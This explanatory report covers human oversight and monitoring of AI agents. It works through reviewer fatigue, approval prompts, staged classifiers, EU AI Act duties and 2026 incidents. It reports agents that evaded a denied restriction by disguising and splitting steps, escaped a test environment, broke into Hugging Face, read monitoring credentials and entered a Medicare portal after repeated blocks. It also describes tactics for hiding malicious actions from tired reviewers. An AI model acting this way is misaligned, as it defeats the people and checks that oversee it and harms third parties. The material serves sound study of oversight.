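Suppose the bank's agents run 50,000 sessions a day and the automated checks flag 1% of them, leaving 500 alerts for people to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 83 hours. Fourteen reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts can cover 84 hours, so a single absence or a burst of late approval records would start a backlog, and any payments on hold would have to wait longer.

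With ten times as many sessions, the bank would need about 139 reviewers. If it keeps its 14 reviewers, it has to cut the flag rate to 0.1%, usually by raising the alert threshold, which causes it to miss more harmful sessions. Reid and colleagues list the failures to expect in systems of many agents, and one is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured this trade-off on web traffic. A fast model closed most requests and passed suspicious ones on for closer analysis, with a limit on the share of harmless requests it could pass on. With a limit of 5%, Cloudflare's Clef model passed on at least 97.6% of the attacks in each of seven families. With a limit of 0.1%, it passed on between 68% and 91%, depending on the family.

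If 50 of the bank's 500,000 daily sessions were harmful and its detector performed like Clef, the detector would miss about one of them at the 5% limit and between 5 and 16 at the 0.1% limit. But at the 5% limit it would also send people 25,000 harmless sessions a day, enough work for almost 700 reviewers. The bank would probably miss more harmful sessions than this, because a genuine invoice paid twice doesn't contain recognisable text the way a web attack does.

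The bank could also keep the flag rate at 1% and let its reviewers spend one minute on each alert instead of ten. This can happen gradually as the queue grows, without anyone deciding on it, especially if nearly all the alerts are false.

### A model of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

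r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, 80% at the 35th review, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files, and labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. A language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions sent for review that let the least danger through.

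| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Human reviewers need to check enough of an agent's actions that dangerous ones don't run unchecked, but reviewing too many fills the queue with harmless actions and tires them before a dangerous one arrives.

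The percentages depend heavily on the test set. Dangerous actions made up 66% of it, close to the safest review rates in the table, and they would be far rarer in a bank. The benefit of reviewing less also depends on how accurate the risk scores are. If they were no better than chance, reviewing everything would be safest in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

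Turan says this is a model, not a study of people. The peak in safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the slope, the capacity or the 20% floor to real reviewers. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

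With C at 25, the bank's 14 reviewers would handle about 36 alerts each and miss about 4% of the harmful sessions among them. If seven reviewers handled the same alerts and spent five minutes on each, they would miss about 30%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how halving the staff could much more than double the misses.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When a guard sent only 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until about 100 harmless actions. However, the simulation appears to assume that the guard always sends the malicious action for review, which a less cautious guard might not do.

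### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users to approve commands before it runs them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

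The decline fits Turan's assumption that reviewers catch less as they tire. But Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one catches 20%, whereas these testers caught less than 20% even near the start. If they are typical of human reviewers, preventing fatigue would solve only a small part of the problem.

The participants in Anthropic's test may not be representative of a bank's payments staff. They worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, and they had a coding task to finish, whereas a payments reviewer's job is to review. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change. It doesn't say how it decided when to swap the prompt, so the people in the longer sessions may have differed in other ways too.

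People did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money.

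Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

By Yan's counts, the standing-rules group blocked about 40% of overreach, and the group that had to approve each action blocked about 60%. The 60% rate is far better than 13.6%, perhaps because there were only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned overreach, whereas a reviewer at the bank might see one harmful session in a hundred alerts. Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful, although the three groups' systems differed in several ways.

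Approval rates are harder to interpret, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean careless review. If only 1% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many approve by reflex. Users' settings are clearer evidence that they tire of prompts, since 62% have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

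*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A payments prompt that names the tool but not the payee or amount would have the same fault.

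### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

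Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for moments when they need to step in. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

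Interrupting an agent works for code, which a user can usually restore, but a manager who notices a wrong transfer a minute later may be too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible, so many companies could manage to review just those. The bank's share would be higher because most invoices end in a transfer.

An agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when an agent is unsure which of two purchase orders an invoice refers to. It helps less with authorization drift, because an agent that treats the manager's mailbox as a sensible place to look has no reason to ask.

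### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The payments agent could trigger this bias by attaching a fluent explanation to each transfer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias and on anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it first.

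Reviewers can also lose skill over time, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A clerk who has reconciled invoices for ten years knows which suppliers split their deliveries and which discrepancies are suspicious. After two years of approving an AI agent's reconciliations, she may be slower to notice those discrepancies, and a new colleague may never learn to spot them.

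Mitchell and colleagues argue a position, and much of their evidence comes from other settings. One study they cite measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about payments staff. The studies of coding agents are more relevant. They found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

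### A cheap check on everything

One remedy is to check everything cheaply and analyse only what that flags, as Anthropic did to cut the overhead of its classifiers to about 1%. If the cheap check costs c₁ per case, the costly one c₂, and a share f of cases goes on to the second, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first check is a probe, a small program that reads internal values the model already computes as it writes. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If the bank could match that rate, 500,000 sessions a day would produce 250 alerts, which seven reviewers could handle.

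An overreaching payments agent is probably harder to detect than a request for help with a chemical weapon, because the request is unlike ordinary traffic and the agent appears to be doing its job thoroughly. A bank that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal activations, and monitoring actions still seems to be expensive. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use in the external deployment of its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour, at a significant computing cost.

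Google has built a similar system, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to early work on recognising objects in images. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model and does better than that model alone at roughly 2% of the cost. By the formula above, passing on 8% of traffic should cost at least 8% as much. The two figures are compatible only if the cases passed on are much cheaper than average to analyse, or if the figures come from different set-ups.

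Claude Code's permission check is closer to the bank's problem because it judges an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first stage that gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons through whatever the first flags.

| Check | Ordinary actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (n = 52) | Staged data thefts missed (n = 1,000) |
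|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also cleared some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. Any later stage that can only clear alerts has this effect, whether a model or a person does the review. Because there were only 52 real cases of overreach, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

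In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and a manager who writes "please sort out the furniture invoice" hasn't approved a change to the supplier's bank details.

The first stage can also wrongly close a case with high confidence. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a detector on six families of web attack and tested it on the seventh. When the seventh was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to reach files outside the permitted folder, the detector rated 37% to 60% of the attacks less than 5% likely to be malicious. When its training data included path traversal, it sent nearly all of the same requests to the next stage. Clef did much better on unfamiliar families,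 though its training data may have included these public attacks.

When an earlier stage mistakenly closes a harmful session, the more expensive later stage can't correct the mistake because it never receives the case. Reading a random sample of closed sessions would reveal few of these mistakes because harmful sessions are rare.

Attackers can flood the later stage too. Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless requests with meaningless parameters and got Clef to forward 97% of them. The bank should therefore limit how many alerts a single supplier or mailbox can generate before someone investigates the source.

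### Letting a model decide

The bank could let a model settle most alerts instead of sending them to people. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

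Results from real use also favor the automated check, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The automated check missed 12% of attacks by the safety company Apollo Research at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

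Anthropic made the automated check the default on several plans in August 2026, but still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then the session is unusually difficult, and the person taking over may have seen little of it.

The automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The bank could help its human reviewers in a similar way by showing them the invoice, the order and the payee before the agent's reasoning. A model could settle questions such as whether a mailbox search fits the task, while unusual transfers still go to a person.

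Turan suggests going further and adjusting the guard's thresholds based on what reviewers approve and reject. Mitchell and colleagues warn about training on such approvals, because a tired reviewer's approval looks the same as a careful one's. The bank should adjust its thresholds only on cases someone has checked independently, such as transfers the supplier has confirmed.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

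Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read plans more closely, perhaps because plans, unlike many commands, describe a purpose. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they notice more danger.

The bank also has to make sure that the agent follows an approved plan. If the manager approves a plan to pay 40 invoices, the payments service could store the approved payees and amounts and refuse any transfer that doesn't match. The manager would then give one approval instead of 40, and the bank wouldn't have to rely on the agent to follow the plan. The manager might still overlook one false account number in a list of 40, so the list should put new or recently changed accounts at the top.

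Mitchell and colleagues suggest a variant in which the agent finishes a unit of work and a person then reviews all the changes together. This would suit corrections to supplier records, if the changes take effect only after the review, but not transfers that have already left the bank.

Reviewers need the right information more than they need a lot of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It recommends highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used, and showing in the permission prompt whether an action can be undone.

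### Rotation, separate roles and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues also propose organisational changes such as breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Rotation should help if reviewers' attention recovers. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so fresh reviewers in similar conditions would still miss most of them.

Practice addresses lost skill more directly, and the bank can calculate how many extra reviewers it would require. If each reviewer spent one day in five reconciling invoices by hand, the bank would need 18 reviewers instead of 14 to handle the same number of alerts. Some of that time would still contribute to oversight, because the invoices they reconcile also provide a check on the agent's work.

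Role separation means that the person who reviews an action doesn't benefit from its approval. At a bank, for example, a manager whose project is waiting for furniture has a reason to approve the invoice quickly, so someone in payments should make the final decision. This removes that incentive but doesn't give the reviewer more time or attention. If the bank measures the reviewer by how many alerts she clears, it gives her a new incentive to approve.

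The bank can't use any of these measures to determine whether its reviewers catch errors. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless but incorrect proposals the organisation has planted. The system blocks each planted action before it takes effect. If the bank planted 50 wrong account numbers and reviewers caught 40, it could estimate their catch rate at roughly 67% to 89%.

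Planted errors seem the most useful of these measures, because they show which of the others work. Mitchell and colleagues caution that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. The bank could reduce this risk by reporting results for the team as a whole and using them to set workloads.

The bank should also use the results when it classifies its agents. Hsu and colleagues point out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. A payments agent whose manager approves every transfer within two seconds should get the same monitoring as an agent that makes payments without approval.

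### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its central requirement, that people can "effectively" oversee such a system. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

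The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. If a bank samples its traces to save on storage, it needs to check that it isn't discarding logs it has to keep.

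These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

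The payments agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because reconciling suppliers' invoices isn't among the listed uses. An agent that assesses whether a person should get a loan generally would be. For that agent, the Act doesn't set a maximum number of alerts per reviewer, a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the bank would have to produce its own evidence that its oversight is effective. Having fourteen reviewers on the rota would be weak evidence if they missed most of the errors planted in their queue.

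## What monitoring caught and missed in real deployments

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use and published some results in March 2026. These agents can access some company systems, including the code for safeguards meant to constrain them. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor receives the full session, including messages, the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. OpenTelemetry's default settings would capture much less.

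A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session after it ends and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. It assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people. The review takes place within 30 minutes of the session's end. If the payments agent paid a wrong account ten minutes into a three-hour session, this kind of monitor might therefore not raise an alert until three hours and 20 minutes later. OpenAI says that faster reviews could eventually let the monitor check actions before they take effect.

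Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agents. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

If there were 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, or roughly seven a day. People can manage to investigate that many, although staff may also have handled less severe alerts, which this figure excludes. A bank that flagged 1% of the same sessions would have had 200,000 alerts.

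Members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the moderate cases. In one, an agent that was denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised part of what it was doing and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, before it gave up and found a permitted approach. A monitor that checked each action separately could easily have missed this. The investigators found that OpenAI's instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour, and they rewrote the instructions. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

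### Why the miss rate is unknown

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. Without that number, the alert count is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. If 500 of the alerts were real misbehaviour in ordinary use, the published figures would fit a monitor that missed another 500 cases and caught half. They would also fit one that missed 60,000 cases, or 0.3% of 20 million sessions, and caught fewer than 1%.

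For the same reason, the absence of top-severity alerts could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor missed a case or rated it too low. The published figures don't show how many of the 1,000 alerts were correct, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the monitor's precision.

OpenAI offers some evidence that the monitor is sensitive: it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that they hadn't. The evidence is limited because employees and the monitor can both easily spot the same obvious problems, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. Employees have little reason to report an agent that reads too much and produces a better answer, so their reports probably don't test whether the monitor catches such cases. The number of reports also matters. If there were ten, a monitor that missed one in ten cases of the kind employees report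 would still have about a 35% chance of catching them all.

In a separate test, agents tried to sabotage code changes and the monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI cautions that this test is in several respects easier for the monitor than real use.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would help only up to a point. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, almost 20,000 of the 20 million sessions could still plausibly be harmful. Staged failures would give OpenAI a better estimate, but only for the kinds of failure it can think of.

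By October 2026, OpenAI had expanded the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, starting with probes of the model's internal activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a reviewer model then examines the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to intervene. OpenAI also tests the system with simulated attacks and audits current traffic. Both are suitable ways to look for missed cases. A bank that rents its model could copy the later layers but usually not the probes.

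### What Datadog learned from its own agents

*What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) is Datadog's account of using its own monitoring software on agents in its internal workflows. It promotes that software, which Datadog sells, but also describes several problems that the bank would probably face.

The first problem was finding the agents. Some applications sent requests directly to model providers such as OpenAI, bypassing the company's approved gateway, so an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them. This happened at a company whose business is monitoring, so a bank's own list of agents may also be incomplete.

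Application logs could record an agent's final request to another system without showing which prompt, document or tool result had led to it. Datadog therefore began connecting these records across each session and logging the user's identity separately from the agent's.

Datadog uses language models to grade other agents' stored conversations. These graders were likely to cause unnecessary alerts because the conversations can contain text that looks like an attack. The graders can't call tools or act for a user, so Datadog evaluated them separately from agents that talk to customers. The bank would need to evaluate its agents separately too if one checked suspicious invoices and another paid them.

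One of Datadog's rules flags sessions in which a prompt seems to request stolen data and a tool then returns sensitive output. Datadog limited the rule to credentials and certain personal data because data such as email addresses often appears in routine work. An alert shows only that data might have leaked. Investigators need a further event, such as a network request, to establish that it left the organization.

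Levine and colleagues are similarly cautious about unusual behaviour. They advise investigating when an agent departs from its baseline, but not treating the departure as evidence of malice, and they wouldn't raise a security alert merely because an agent's costs had risen. MI9 likewise treats drift as a risk factor rather than a violation.

They also describe a controlled test in which a malicious add-on for a coding agent ran its commands before the model had read the add-on's text. The model then refused to use the add-on, but a credential had already leaked. A monitor that recorded only the model's inputs and outputs would have shown a successful refusal.

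Datadog's account gives no figures for alerts, false alerts or missed cases, so it is more useful as a guide to what a company should record than as evidence of how well detection works. Most detailed accounts of this kind come from companies that build models or sell monitoring, and a bank that uses an agent for payments, for example, has less reason to publish its failures.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

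Known incidents provide a different kind of evidence, because investigators can work backwards from the harm to the records.

| Incident in 2026 | Setting | When the agent acted | When someone noticed | Who noticed | Records at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal agent gave bad advice | Ordinary business use | March | Within about two hours | Meta; the person or system is unclear | The agent's written answer; other records unclear |
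| OpenAI's agent entered a Medicare statistics portal | Internal evaluation | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | Yes, at both organisations |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Internal cybersecurity evaluation | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, including an earlier alert |
| An OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot | Training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring system | Yes, with live monitoring |

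Only the Meta incident happened in ordinary business use. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on that answer exposed a large amount of data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) gives a simpler version, in which an engineer followed faulty guidance from a routine query. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

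Agent telemetry would have been of limited use here, because a person took the harmful step. The agent's trace would show a question and an answer, while the change to data permissions would appear under the engineer's name. An authorization check might have stopped the agent from posting without permission, but it couldn't have evaluated whether the advice was sound. A control on the data would have been more reliable, because it could require a second approval for such a change whether a person or an agent requested it.

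### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Medicare incident from government documents released in November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

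OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* apparently counts from the American date of the intrusion. By Australian dates, OpenAI took 83 days, 54 to find the incident and 29 to report it. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

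The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. They saw it about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the intrusion.

OpenAI found the incident in its stored runs, and Services Australia later used its own logs to check what the agent had done. The agent had been blocked repeatedly before it got through. A rule that flagged a series of refused requests followed by a successful one might have caught the incident in June, though it would also flag employees who mistype their passwords.

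OpenAI could do its review only because it had kept records of runs that raised no concern at the time. A bank that stored only flagged traces couldn't do such a review.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had much earlier warnings of the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describe a series of signs that agents were leaving their test environment:

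- About a month before the 27 June alert, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- In early July, the agents' interference with an internal software tool caused an outage.
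- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.
- On 20 July, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took four more days to work out that its agents were responsible. During that time, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

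OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and the failure on 27 June was in how people handled that alert. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, is therefore a little unfair when he says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this".

Whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision depends partly on how many similar alerts they received and what else they knew. If they received hundreds and nearly all were harmless, stopping the evaluation each time would have been disruptive. But an alert about the message board would look more serious to staff who knew about the earlier reports of agents reaching the internet.

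OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it ran the test, and replaying one incident doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms. The warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and no one acted on the 27 June alert.

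In OpenAI's September training run, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*.

The monitoring system can also become a target. During the July activity, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Wang and colleagues had identified this kind of risk for MI9 but left testing it to future work. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at the security company NormCyber, advises organisations to log agents' actions in a store the agents can't alter. The credentials for that store and for the sensors that feed it also need to be protected from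 the agents.

### What carries over to an enterprise

The three OpenAI incidents were laboratory runs, so they don't show how often a payments agent would misbehave. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the tasks involved finding and exploiting security flaws. The Medicare agent also lacked a public model's usual safeguards. An agent that reconciles invoices does a different job and, if the bank is careful, has far fewer tools.

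The larger totals in the news are no better a guide. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* relays an Axios report that the two companies were examining tens of thousands of cases. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the companies can run hundreds of thousands of tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one evaluation, but the task was impossible without escaping.

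The organisational failures apply more readily to other deployments. OpenAI concluded that guardrails it already used in production would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The bank could make the same mistake if its developers gave a test version of the payments agent real credentials but left monitoring off because it was only a test. Any environment that can reach real accounts should have the same checks as the live one.

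The bank should also decide in advance which alerts stop an agent automatically. For example, if the payments agent contacts a system outside its approved list, the bank could suspend the agent's tools before investigating. A similar rule would have removed the choice that OpenAI's on-call staff faced on 27 June. The bank would have to test the stop regularly by withdrawing the transfer tool during a drill and measuring how long the agent takes to lose access.

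Tool failures deserve more attention. Sabin reports that in one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. If the purchase-order system goes down at the end of the month, the payments agent still has invoices to clear and may look for the data elsewhere. The bank could pause affected tasks during an outage.

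An incident can also involve more than one organisation. If the payments agent damages a supplier's system, the bank needs to know whom to call. If another company's agent gets into the bank's systems, the first warning might be an email from a stranger, so someone has to read the security mailbox promptly and have the authority to take a system offline.

Someone in the company also has to consider both security breaches and agent misbehavior as explanations for an incident. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team may look for an intruder and close the case when it finds a legitimate agent, while the staff who run the agent may see a clever workaround and not think of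 it as a security problem.

### How many organisations monitor their agents

Adoption figures come mostly from companies and groups with something to promote, and they measure confidence more than actual monitoring. The AIUC-1 Consortium, an industry group that promotes a security framework for agents, reports in a briefing that only 21% of executives had complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) notes that a Stanford research lab and more than 40 security executives contributed to the briefing, but that doesn't make it an independent survey.

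According to the same briefing, 80% of organisations surveyed had seen risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorized access. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well each organisation monitored its agents. The other 20% might have had well-behaved agents or failed to notice risky behaviour. An organisation that improves its monitoring could report more incidents the following year even if its agents behaved better.

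According to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), 29% of organisations told Cisco, which sells security products, that they were prepared to secure their agent deployments. Most of the organisations planned to deploy agents. Being prepared could mean anything from having a written policy to being able to block a transfer, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations monitor agents while they run.

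IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports on a survey by WanAware, a monitoring vendor, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. For the payments agent, measuring impact is more useful, because a bank that knows its agent is misbehaving still has to work out which transfers to recall.

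The same article cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that detections of risky behaviour were growing 2.5 times as fast for agents as for people. This may largely reflect the growing number of agents. A rate per agent, or per thousand tasks, would be more informative.

Reporting from late 2026 doesn't show what monitoring caught or missed. In *AI agents introduced added danger, insecurity in 2026*, Higgins interviews executives, mostly from security companies, who describe a difficult transition from experimenting with agents to using them. Dominik Angerer, who heads the software company Storyblok, worries that engineers may run agents on their own computers without proper isolation. A survey can easily miss these agents because the executive who answers it may not know they exist.

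To get better figures, researchers would need to compare each organisation's list of agents with its network traffic and the logs of its main systems, then stage a harmless violation to see whether anyone responds. Evidence on whether monitoring reduces incidents will take even longer to get. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab that contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls for agents and those with only general governance.
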